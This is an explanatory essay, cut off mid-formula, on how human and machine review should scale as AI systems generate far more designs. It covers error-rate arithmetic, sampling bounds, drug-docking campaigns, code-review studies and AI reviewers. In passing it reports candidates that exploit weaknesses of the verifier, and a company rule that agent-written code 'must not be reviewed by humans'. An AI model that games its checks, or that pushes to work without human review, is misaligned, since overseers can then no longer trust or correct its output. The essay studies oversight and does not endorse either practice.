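# How much review should grow when automated systems generate far more designs

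## What a fixed error rate does as the number of designs rises

Automated design is the use of software, today mostly large language models and other generative models, to propose new things for people to build or run, such as a protein, a neural network layer or a change to a program. Proposing a design takes little effort, but finding out whether it works takes much more, because someone has to make the protein in a laboratory, train the network or run the program, and then judge the result. The number of proposals can therefore grow a hundredfold while the capacity to check them barely grows. How much review should grow in response depends on errors, and the simplest case is a checker whose error rate stays the same as the number of designs rises.

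### From proposal to acceptance

Such systems typically work in four steps. A generator produces candidates. An automatic screen, which takes little time or effort, rejects some of them. A review, which takes more of both, examines some or all of the rest. The operator then accepts what is left, and each accepted design goes into use or becomes the starting point for further work. A *candidate* is a generated design that has not yet been accepted or rejected, and the *volume*, N, is the number of candidates that a system generates in a given period or search.

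The design of AI components offers a well-documented example. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language-model agents invent layers for neural networks, write the code, train small models and analyse the results before the next attempt. The target was linear attention, a family of mechanisms that relate the words of a text to one another using computation that grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the length. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In 1,350 experiments, the new layer beat DeltaNet, a human-designed layer, and passed the screen. The researchers tested about 150 of these designs in models of 340 million parameters, where 105 reached state-of-the-art results,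 and then tested five of the 105 at 1.3 billion. About 1,200 designs that passed the first screen got no second test, and about three in ten of those retested fell short of state-of-the-art results.

Other systems arrange the steps differently. Genesys, a system for inventing language-model architectures described in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025), holds its first review before any code is written. One agent drafts a proposal, another scores it as a hostile referee would, and the system implements only proposals that score above a threshold. Of 1,162 designs, 1,062 then went through full verification by training, at model sizes from 14 to 350 million parameters, with fewer designs trained at each larger size. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach from architectures to training-data curation and reinforcement-learning algorithms,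 with quick tests that can reject a flawed candidate before a compute-intensive run. Some projects work at a much smaller volume. The agents in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), sixteen of them running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a budget of only 80 iterations.

Most offices already meet generated designs in the form of code changes. A programmer, or an AI agent on the programmer's behalf, submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times,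 so each reviewer's load doubled.

The gap between generation and testing is far wider for molecules. In *BoltzGen*, Stark, Faltings and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to design 60,000 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against each of nine target proteins. They tested 15 per target in the laboratory, or one in 4,000, and found a strong binder for six of the nine targets.

### The count and the proportion

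A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a test suite, a scoring program, an AI judge or a person. The screen and the review are both verifiers, and the review checks the candidates that the screen accepts. A good candidate does its job outside the test. For example, the layer still helps in a full-sized model, the code change introduces no defect, or the protein binds. All other candidates are bad. The *review budget* is the human time or computation available for checking candidates.

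The *base rate*, p, is the share of candidates that are good before any checking. The *true-positive rate*, τ, is the probability that the verifier accepts a given good candidate, and the *false-positive rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a given bad one. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are good.

Out of N candidates, Np are good on average and N(1 − p) are bad. The verifier accepts a share τ of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, which gives:

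- expected good designs accepted = Npτ
- expected bad designs accepted = N(1 − p)f
- precision = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a theoretical study of systems that retrain on what they accept, derives the same formula for bad acceptances, assuming that the system draws its candidates independently. The average does not depend on that assumption, but the spread around it does. Automated searches build new designs from old ones, and related designs can share a flaw. Xu and colleagues report that about 78% of the successful ASI-Arch designs found after the first 900 attempts had a parent among those 900. A real batch may therefore contain far fewer or far more bad designs than the formula predicts.

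The number of designs doesn't affect precision, the share of accepted designs that are good, because it scales the counts of good and bad accepted designs equally. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is good (p = 1%), and that the verifier accepts one in a hundred bad candidates (f = 1%) and nine in ten good ones (τ = 90%). Suppose also that a team has time to recheck 100 accepted designs.

| | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
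|---|---|---|
| Good candidates | 10 | 10,000 |
| Bad candidates | 990 | 990,000 |
| Good designs accepted | 9 | 9,000 |
| Bad designs accepted | about 10 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 48% | 48% |
| Share of accepted designs the team can recheck | 100% | 0.5% |

Even if a verifier wrongly accepts only 1% of bad candidates, more than half of the designs it accepts are bad, because bad candidates outnumber good ones 99 to 1 at the start. That share is the same in both columns, but the number of accepted designs grows a thousandfold, and the team can no longer review them all. At 1,000 candidates, the team could check all 19 accepted designs with most of its time left over. It reaches capacity at about 5,300 candidates. At a million, if it picks 100 accepted designs at random and judges every one correctly, it removes about 52 bad designs and leaves more than 9,800.

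Whether the number of designs matters depends on how the operator uses the accepted ones. An operator who wants a single design cares only about precision. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzes this case for AI systems that generate many answers and submit one. The chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer is correct, counting it as a failure if none are accepted, is the precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. With the rates above, this is about 8% for 10 candidates, 41% for 100 and 48% for 1,000. The batch of 1,000 almost certainly contains a good candidate, but the verifier cannot distinguish it from the bad ones it also accepts, so a larger batch would leave the chance at about 48%.

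A company that merges every accepted code change is in a different position, because each bad change can do damage. A design in use also has many chances to fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures of a deployed language model by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure per query. This is a first approximation that ignores correlated and adversarial behaviour. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude on this estimate. For a large set of accepted designs, total failures grow with both the number of bad designs and the number of times each is used.

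All of this assumes that p, τ and f stay constant. The base rate, p, can fall as a search uses up the easy ideas. Avestimehr and colleagues call the result a contamination trap, in which new valid discoveries become rare while the verifier keeps admitting bad candidates at the same rate. If p drops from 1% to 0.1% in the example and nothing else changes, precision drops from 48% to about 8%. The false-positive rate may also rise if a wider search turns up more *artifacts*, bad candidates that score well because they exploit a weakness of the verifier.

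### Two meanings of reviewing a fixed fraction

Under *fixed-number review*, a team reviews the same number of designs however many are generated. Under *fixed-fraction review*, it reviews the same share, such as a tenth. The second policy increases review in proportion to the number of designs, but it must also specify what happens to the other nine-tenths. The team can discard them, as a drug laboratory does with molecules it never makes, or use them unreviewed, as a software company does when it merges code that no colleague has read.

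Suppose the screen has the rates given above and people review a random tenth of the designs that pass it, which is also a constant share of all candidates (about 0.19%). Suppose too that the reviewers recognise every good design and wrongly accept one in five of the bad designs they see. That error rate is optimistic if the reviewers are prone to *correlated errors*, mistakes that several checks tend to make on the same candidate, because every bad design they see has already passed the screen.

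| Designs in use | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed designs discarded: good | 0.9 | 900 |
| Unreviewed designs discarded: bad | 0.2 | 198 |
| Unreviewed designs used: good | 9 | 9,000 |
| Unreviewed designs used: bad | 9.1 | 9,108 |

Discarding the unreviewed designs leaves about one forty-sixth as many bad designs in use as keeping them does, and it raises precision to 82%. It also discards 8,100 good designs that had passed the screen for every million candidates. Using the unreviewed designs keeps those good ones, but precision is then about 50%, hardly better than with the screen alone. Under either policy, the number of bad designs in use rises a thousandfold when the volume does. Reviewing a constant fraction of designs changes the number of bad ones in use per candidate, but the total still grows in proportion to volume.

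This example assumes that the tenth is chosen at random. A laboratory would rank its molecules first and test only the top of the list, so its results depend heavily on the ranking. Stark and colleagues tested this by accident. An early version of BoltzGen contained a flaw that made its ranking and filtering close to random, and experiments on its designs found no binders. In similar experiments with the repaired version, on two targets with seven designs each, one design bound the first target and all seven bound the second. The samples are tiny, and a signal in that assay is weak evidence of how tightly a molecule binds, but the 60,000 candidates per target are of little use to a laboratory that can test only seven and has no way to choose among them.

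In software, most unreviewed designs go into use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, though people reviewed more changes than before. If those percentages start from the same months as the volume figure, the number of changes with some human review rose about 2.4 times and the number with none about ninefold. People approved many of the changes they reviewed without comment, and the share of pull requests with a written remark from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%, so "unreviewed" here means that no person reviewed the change, though an AI tool may have checked it. Some firms have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents, which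 include the rule that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

The quality figures from the study by He and colleagues are better than the example would suggest. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one fell slightly, and bug fixes after a merge did not become more common. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. As developers took up AI, the number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while all pull requests rose by about 1.8, so the company had more visible mistakes to deal with even though the rate of them fell.

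### What a clean sample can establish

A team that cannot review everything may check a random sample of accepted designs and find no failures. The standard way to bound the failure rate is then the rule of three. If n random checks find no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To see why, suppose the true failure rate is q, so the chance of n clean checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a q close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. They credit it to Hanley and apply it for n above 30.

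After 100 checks with no failures, a failure rate as high as 3% is therefore still plausible, and after 300, a rate as high as 1%. More than half of what the verifier in the worked example accepts is bad, so even ten checks in a row with no failures would be very unlikely. The rule matters for pipelines whose failures are rare enough for a sample to miss.

When a pile of designs is large, the sample needed to bound its failure rate does not depend on the size of the pile. Three hundred clean checks bound the rate at 1% whether the pile holds 20,000 accepted designs or 2 million. But a 1% failure rate means 200 bad designs in the smaller pile and 20,000 in the larger. To be confident that the larger pile has no more than 200, a team has to lower the bound to 0.01%, which takes 30,000 clean checks. A team that needs assurance about the number of bad designs therefore has to increase its sample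 in proportion to the pile.

The rule also has conditions that are easy to break. The checks must be random draws, so a clean result on the 100 best-ranked designs, or on the 100 easiest to test, is no guide to the rest. The result applies to the batch that was sampled, and to next month's designs only if the generator and the screen have not changed. Reviewers must also recognise bad designs when they see them. If they miss one in five, 100 clean checks put the upper bound on the true rate at 3.75%, not 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a related limit for safety tests of AI models. When the true rate of harm is below a floor that depends on how many trials the evaluators can run, a clean result from roughly independent trials is not informative evidence that the model meets the safety threshold, however varied the prompts are.

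### Four answers and two questions of fact

A team has four main options for review as the number of designs, N, rises. It can review a fixed number of designs, or it can review a constant share of them, so that review grows in step with generation. It can also make the standard for acceptance stricter as N rises, to lower the false-positive rate. Or it can generate only as many designs as it can check, and change the kind of check where more of the same would not help. The arithmetic of a constant error rate does not settle which option is best. That depends largely on whether the selected designs are concentrated where the verifier makes mistakes, which would make their false-positive rate higher than the measured one, and on whether further checks catch new errors or miss the same ones as earlier checks.

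## The case for reviewing a fixed number of designs

Reviewing a fixed number of designs suits any search that needs only a few good ones. A drug company wants a handful of molecules to develop further, and a laboratory looking for a better neural network layer may want just one. If a ranking puts good designs near the top, reviewers can start there and stop once they have found enough, however long the rest of the list is.

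### Why volume does not hurt a search for one design

If an operator submits one accepted candidate at random, the probability of success is the precision times the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. Iyengar proves this result, and the derivation is short. Let a be the chance that any one candidate is both good and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted, whether good or bad. In the notation used so far, a = pτ and s = pτ + (1 − p)f, so the precision is a/s.

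Choosing at random among the accepted candidates amounts to shuffling all N and taking the first one that the verifier accepts. For the choice to fall on the candidate in position k, and for that candidate to be good, the verifier must reject the k − 1 candidates before it, and candidate k must be both good and accepted. If the candidates are independent, the chance of this is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding up the chances for every position from 1 to N gives a geometric series with a simple sum:

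success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Only the second factor depends on N, and it rises towards 1, so success never falls as volume rises and levels off at the precision. If one candidate in a hundred is good and the verifier accepts nine in ten good ones, as in the earlier example, the formula gives these chances of success for three false-positive rates:

| Candidates (N) | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
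|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 41% | 57% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 48% | 90% | 100% |

With ten candidates, the quality of the verifier hardly matters, because the usual failure is that it accepts nothing. Iyengar proves that false acceptances can lower the chance of success by at most the number of candidates times the false-positive rate, which is small when there are few candidates. With a thousand candidates, nearly all failures come from false acceptances. The verifier in the first column accepts about one candidate in 53, so the chance of success is close to its limit after a few hundred candidates.

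Once the verifier has accepted one candidate, the operator can stop, because generating more does not improve the odds of success. Iyengar simulated this policy on programming-contest problems, using error rates measured on real programs and tests. Stopping at the first accepted program for each problem succeeded about as often as spending the full budget and cost 5% to 25% less. Success also levels off when selecting among real outputs. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, answered competition mathematics problems many times each, at least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

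Human review can raise success above that limit, and the number of reviews needed does not depend on N. Suppose a reviewer who always recognises a good design checks accepted candidates one at a time. If P is the precision, the chance of finding at least one good design in k reviews is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. At a precision of 48%, five reviews give a 96% chance. If good candidates become ten times rarer and precision drops to 8%, the team needs 35 reviews for a 95% chance. These numbers are the same for ten thousand candidates as for ten billion, provided the verifier has accepted enough of them to review.

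All of this assumes that the candidates are independent. Iyengar lists duplicates and near-duplicates among the factors the formula leaves out, and expects them to bias its predictions most at large N. If five accepted designs are variations on one idea, the team learns most of what it could from the other four by reviewing the first. Reviewers who work from the top of a ranking therefore have to spread their choices across different kinds of design.

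### What drug docking has found

Drug discovery provides the best evidence for fixed-number review. A docking program tries a computer model of a molecule in many positions inside the pocket of a target protein and scores the fit. Chemical suppliers offer to synthesise, to order, any of billions of molecules that nobody has made yet. These candidates come from lists of known reactions and building blocks rather than from an AI model, but there are far more of them than anyone can test, as in other automated design.

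In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) docked three libraries of molecules against a receptor that helps regulate immune responses and inflammation. For each library, they discarded molecules with poor scores, then those that lacked suitable hydrogen bonds or resembled known cannabinoids. They grouped similar molecules so that one could represent each group, inspected the top of the shortlist by eye, and ordered the most promising molecules.

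| | 7 million molecules | 1.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and shapes tried per molecule | 576,200 | 143,500 | 579,700 |
| Shortlist for inspection | about 7,000 | about 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| Molecules tested | 34 | 151 | 290 |
| Share of the library tested | 1 in 206,000 | 1 in 10.6 million | 1 in 9 million |
| Confirmed binders | 6 | 16 | 49 |

The largest library was about 370 times the size of the smallest, but the shortlist did not grow, partly because the team required better scores from the larger libraries. Laboratory testing grew about ninefold. This is far closer to reviewing a fixed number of designs than to increasing review in proportion to volume, though the number was not strictly fixed.

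About 17% of the tested molecules were confirmed binders in both the smallest library (7 million molecules) and the largest (2.6 billion). The larger library did raise the hit rate among the best-scoring molecules, and above all it produced much stronger ones. Its best agonist, a molecule that switches a receptor on, bound more than 14 times as tightly as the best molecule from the small library and took effect at a concentration of 2.5 nanomolar. None of the small library's hits had any measurable effect on the receptor's activity.

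The comparison has several weaknesses. Rachman and colleagues call the smaller campaign underpowered because they tested only 34 molecules. With six binders out of 34, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%, so the matching 17% figures are weak evidence on whether the rate changed. The team also docked the two libraries against different shapes of the receptor, one active and one inactive, and measured binding with different assays. Docking scores correlated very weakly with how tightly molecules bound.

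A larger library did not always help either. The 1.6-billion campaign had a hit rate of about 11%, lower than the 7-million library's, but the program had tried only a quarter as many positions for each molecule. The true rate may be higher, because the team ran the full binding test on only 22 of the 49 molecules that looked promising. Even so, a larger library is of doubtful value if the operator has to score each candidate less carefully to screen it.

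For a much better-known target, *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a library of 1.7 billion molecules with an earlier one of 99 million. The target was AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin-like antibiotics. The researchers tested 1,521 molecules from the larger library and 44 from the smaller. According to the commentary *Virtual screening. Validated*, the hit rate, counting even weak inhibitors, roughly doubled from 11.4% with the smaller library to 22.4% with the larger. When the comparison used 44 molecules from each library, the rates were 11.4% and 47.7%, so the larger library did about four times as well with the same number of tests.

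But Liu and colleagues also found that 44 tests are too few to measure a hit rate. When they drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rates became stable only at several hundred molecules. Reviewing a fixed number of designs can be enough, but that number may need to be larger than the few dozen molecules that docking teams usually test.

The closest thing to a controlled test of fixed-number review comes from Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*. ChemSTEP is a search method that avoids docking a whole library. It docks a random sample, picks a varied set of high scorers, docks the molecules that most resemble them, and repeats. The researchers used it on 13.2 billion molecules, again with AmpC as the target, and compared 187 of the molecules it found with the 187 top-scoring molecules from the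 earlier campaign on 1.7 billion. They counted inhibitors that worked at concentrations below 13 micromolar:

| | 1.7 billion molecules | 13.2 billion molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules compared | 187 | 187 |
| Inhibitors below 13 micromolar | 11 | 27 |
| Strongest inhibitor | 860 nanomolar | 220 nanomolar |

Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as 11 against 27. But the result concerns a single enzyme, which the laboratory has studied for years, and many of the strongest inhibitors in both sets share one chemical group. The ranking was also far from perfect. The earlier campaign found a 460-nanomolar inhibitor that was almost twice as potent as the best of the 187 top-scoring molecules, but its score ranked only 391st among the molecules tested, so a team that stopped at 187 would have missed it.

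These gains don't contradict the formula, in which success stops improving once N is large, because the formula describes a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Every accepted candidate is then as likely to be good as any other. A docking program gives each molecule a score, and Liu and colleagues found that hit rates and potency improved steadily as scores did. A larger library contains more molecules with very good scores, so a team that tests the same number can choose better ones. This advantage lasts only while better scores still indicate better molecules, and Mailhot and colleagues report that docking artifacts begin to appear beyond roughly the top one in a million.

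A team also doesn't have to find the best molecule in the library. Rachman and colleagues took one modest binder from the library of 7 million and tested variations on it. The best eight bound 10 to 140 times as tightly as the original. When a few decent starting points lead to strong designs after further work, a team can tolerate overlooking most of the good candidates. The number overlooked is still large. Liu and colleagues found about fifty times as many inhibitors as the earlier campaign had, and concluded that big libraries contain many more than anyone tests.

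### Sampling a batch

Reviewers can also check a fixed number of designs chosen at random, ignoring the ranking, to estimate how many bad designs the whole batch contains. Factories have used this method, now called acceptance sampling, for about a century. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories set out the mathematics in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). An inspector draws n items at random from a batch, counts the defective ones, and passes the batch if the count is no more than a limit, c.

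As with the rule of three, the size of the batch hardly matters. If a share q of a batch of N items is defective, the standard error of the estimate from n random checks is

√( q(1 − q)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

The batch size appears only in the last fraction, which is close to 1 whenever the sample is a small part of the batch. Suppose 5% of the designs are bad and the team checks 300. The estimate will usually fall within 2.1 percentage points of the truth for a batch of 1,000 and within 2.5 points for a batch of a million, so a thousandfold increase in volume adds less than half a point to the margin of error.

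The rule for passing a batch is equally insensitive to volume. With n = 300 and c = 0, a single bad design in the sample fails the whole batch. A large batch then passes with probability (1 − q)³⁰⁰:

| Share of the batch that is bad | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A team that runs an automated pipeline can detect falling quality with little effort by reviewing a fixed number of designs. Rechecking 300 accepted designs every month would clearly show a fall in precision from 48% to 8%, however many designs the pipeline generates. Reviewing only the top-ranked designs would tell the team much less about the rest, since the top designs may stay good while the lower-ranked ones get worse.

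But sampling only gives a rough estimate of how many designs are bad. By the rule of three, 300 checks with no failures are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%, so a million accepted designs could still include 10,000 bad ones. If the operator uses all million designs, the review will have prevented almost none of the damage from the bad ones.

Dodge and Romig's method for removing defects required much more inspection. When a batch failed, the factory inspected every item in it and replaced the defective ones. With n = 300 and c = 0, the average share of bad items that gets through in large batches is q(1 − q)³⁰⁰. This never exceeds about 0.12%, a maximum it reaches when q is about 0.33%, because cleaner batches contain fewer defects and dirtier ones nearly always fail. At that defect rate, though, 63% of batches fail. With a million designs per batch, reviewers would have to fully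 review about 630,000 designs per batch on average, and about 1,200 bad designs would still get through.

Software teams could discard a failed batch and generate another, which a factory could seldom afford to do. That keeps the number of reviews low, but it doesn't remove the bad designs from batches that pass. A batch of a million designs, of which 0.33% are bad, has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, about 3,300 bad designs get through. A factory also samples every batch, so its inspectors' work grows with the number of batches. The total sample stays at 300 only if the operator treats the entire output as one batch and makes one decision about all of it.

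### When a fixed number is enough

Drug docking suits fixed-number review for reasons that other fields may not share. The company needs only a few successful molecules, and its ranking is informative enough that choosing from the top beats choosing at random. Fixed-number review depends heavily on that ranking. Stark and colleagues got no binders from their protein designs because a flaw had scrambled theirs. Most important, nobody uses a molecule that the laboratory has not made, so bad candidates further down the list never reach a patient, and their number can grow a thousandfold without doing any harm.

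The laboratory test is also a much better check than the screening score. In the 7-million campaign, eight of the 34 molecules seemed to bind, but further tests showed that two of the eight were clumping into particles that can mimic a real effect. A reviewer who reads a generated design and finds it plausible has no comparable measurement, and may accept the same flawed but plausible designs that the screen did.

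Searches for AI components meet these conditions only in part. ASI-Arch needed only a few good layers, but it also used designs that nobody had reviewed, because a design that had passed only its first screen could become the parent of others and pass its flaws on to them.

For code changes, reviewing a fixed number fails if the company merges the rest unreviewed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of changes roughly tripled. If people had kept reviewing the same number as before, every additional change would have been merged without human review. To keep unreviewed code out of its product without increasing human review, the company would have had to leave about two-thirds of the changes unmerged, which would have defeated the purpose of asking engineers to double their output.

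## The case for growing review in step with generation

If a company uses every design it accepts, the obvious alternative to a fixed number of reviews is to increase review as fast as generation. People could not do that much reviewing, so machines would do most of it, and the company would reserve part of its total computation for checking. It could set that share in advance or calculate it from measurements of the generator and the verifier.

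The proposal depends on machines being good enough at checking designs. If checking a design is easier than producing it, a model can usefully review an equally capable model's work, and review can grow with the number of designs.

### Whether checking is easier than generating

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it across a wide range of tasks. A shopper can compare two phones without knowing how to build either, and a referee spends far less time on a paper than its authors did. Computer science has a formal version of this idea. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of finding one. Solving a very large sudoku may take a long search,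 while checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one, using halting programs as a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that prints a word and exits, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The complexity class NP is not evidence for the general claim, because it is defined to include only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

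Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the example compares making an easy case with judging a hard one. He gave the example of a pile of sand that has to be more than six feet tall. A worker can meet the requirement by piling the sand twelve feet high, but a pile very close to six feet is hard to judge. Christiano thought everyday delegation was a better guide, and there people usually find it easier to check work than to do it.

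His reply suggests a policy of accepting only designs that are clearly good. For example, a reviewer can require every loop in a program to have a fixed limit, so that anyone can see that the program stops. Under this policy, the operator loses some good designs whose quality is hard to demonstrate.

None of these arguments shows how hard a particular design is to check. Leike describes a pattern with many instances, but a given design may be an exception. Wentworth's example rules out a checker that works on every program, but a reviewer may still see at a glance that a particular program will stop. Christiano's reply applies where the person who asked for the work can recognise success. If a neural network layer helps a small model but fails in a large one, that person can't recognise the failure until someone has trained the large model.

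Checking a design can take less skill than producing it but cost much more. A laboratory technician can measure whether a protein binds without knowing how to design one, but the measurement costs far more than generating the design. The same is true of testing neural network layers. Software is the most promising field for growing review in step with generation, since a model can read a code change and run its tests in minutes. It also has the best evidence on what happens when human reviewers have to absorb the extra volume.

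### What happened when code outgrew its reviewers

Even a modest rise in volume can cause long delays if review capacity stays the same. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average time from submission to completed review is

1 / (changes the reviewer can handle per day − changes that arrive per day)

A reviewer who can handle ten changes a day and receives seven finishes each one in a third of a day on average, including the time it waits. If arrivals rise by 36%, to about 9.5 a day, the average rises to two days, six times as long. If capacity also rises by 36%, the average falls to a quarter of a day. Real teams have several reviewers and can hurry, but their delays also rise steeply as they approach full capacity.

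The largest study of this pressure is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, updated in November 2026 and not peer reviewed. Woodruff (2026) gives its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The data cover 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. They include code activity, calendars, entries in issue trackers (where teams list features to build and bugs to fix) and the dates on which firms adopted AI tools. Firms adopted the tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare each firm before and after adoption with firms that had not yet adopted them.

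The estimates have grown between versions. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reported those of an earlier draft:

| Change after adopting AI | Earlier draft | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time to get through review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Reviewers' comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed work | no significant rise | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

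The November figures are for coding agents, and the time in that column runs from submission to approval. The earlier draft measured the time to review and merge, which rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. In the November version, completed work means issues resolved in a firm's tracker. The AI assistants that came before agents had almost no effect on the number of issues resolved.

A change waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding. The amount of code rose by 44%, so these firms increased human review roughly in step with generation by moving people out of coding. They can't repeat that for long, because if reviewing takes a fifth of engineers' time, a fivefold increase in review would take all of it.

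Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to AI output by approving changes without reading them properly, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and he interprets the gap between a 35.7% rise in pull requests and a 13.7% rise in resolved issues as a sign that reviewers are catching faults. That is plausible, but developers may also be splitting the same work into more changes, or writing code that doesn't address a listed issue. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, discussed a preliminary version of the paper that covered 100,000 engineers and found no significant rise in features shipped. The company pointed to constraints outside review, such as deciding requirements and deploying software, and to engineers spending the saved time on more thorough testing.

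The evidence on quality is also weaker than the sample size suggests. Woodruff notes that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and that bug reports are weak evidence about serious outages, on which the paper has no data. In one of its 21 interviews, an engineer blamed AI-generated changes for outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

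At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, and a growing share of them instead received no human review. The average pull request also grew by more than a third after developers started using AI, so the count of changes understates the extra reading. The typical firm in the Harvard data saw a much smaller rise in volume. Teams may keep reading carefully when volume rises by a third and stop when it triples. Both studies fit that pattern but cannot establish it, because one of them covers a single company, which may be unusual for many reasons.

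Public software projects show a similar loss between writing and release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised recorded code changes by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. Review is one of several steps where the extra code could have stalled.

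Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. These projections depend on the model's assumption that review remains the constraint, but they show how strong the incentive is to hand review to machines. As Woodruff points out, a firm can also get faster approvals by loosening its rules for automatic acceptance, and its statistics on review time would look the same.

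### Handing the reading to machines

According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms in the Harvard data have already adopted AI review tools, though people still write most of the reviews and comments. Those people contribute partly by knowing the code, since 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with it. A firm cannot quickly hire more reviewers with that knowledge, and a machine reviewer needs some substitute for it, such as access to the rest of the code.

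In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025), OpenAI describes training a dedicated reviewing agent that can search the whole code base, not only the changed lines, and run code to test a suspicion. OpenAI chose to miss some real defects in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers stop listening to a reviewer that is often wrong, and that a tool can't catch defects if nobody uses it. OpenAI sells the product, so its judgement of how well the agent works needs independent confirmation.

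Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes a day, 50 of which contain a serious defect, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to investigate each warning.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes flagged, of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Sound changes flagged, of 950 | 190 | about 10 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 19% | 76% |
| Engineers' time per day | 59 hours | 10 hours |
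| Defective changes missed | 5 | 20 |

The sensitive setting finds 15 more defects a day for 49 more hours of work, or a little over three hours per additional defect. That would be worthwhile for pacemaker software but a poor use of time for an internal dashboard. The gain also depends on engineers investigating the 190th false alarm as carefully as the first. If they become less careful, the sensitive setting may catch fewer defects than the less sensitive one.

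Human work still grows with volume under either setting. At 10,000 changes a day, the cautious reviewer produces about 400 warnings, which take people about 100 hours to investigate, and misses 200 defective changes. To hold both human hours and missed defects steady, the operator would need a machine reviewer that improves as volume rises. More computation may provide some of that improvement, so the operator has to decide how much to use.

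### How much computation to spend on checking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the best division for language models that solve mathematics problems. The model writes S solutions to a problem. The same model, or a version fine-tuned for checking, then examines each solution V times, each time writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The system averages the V verdicts on each solution and submits the solution with the highest average. If one check uses λ times as much text as one solution, the total computation is proportional to

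C = S(1 + λV)

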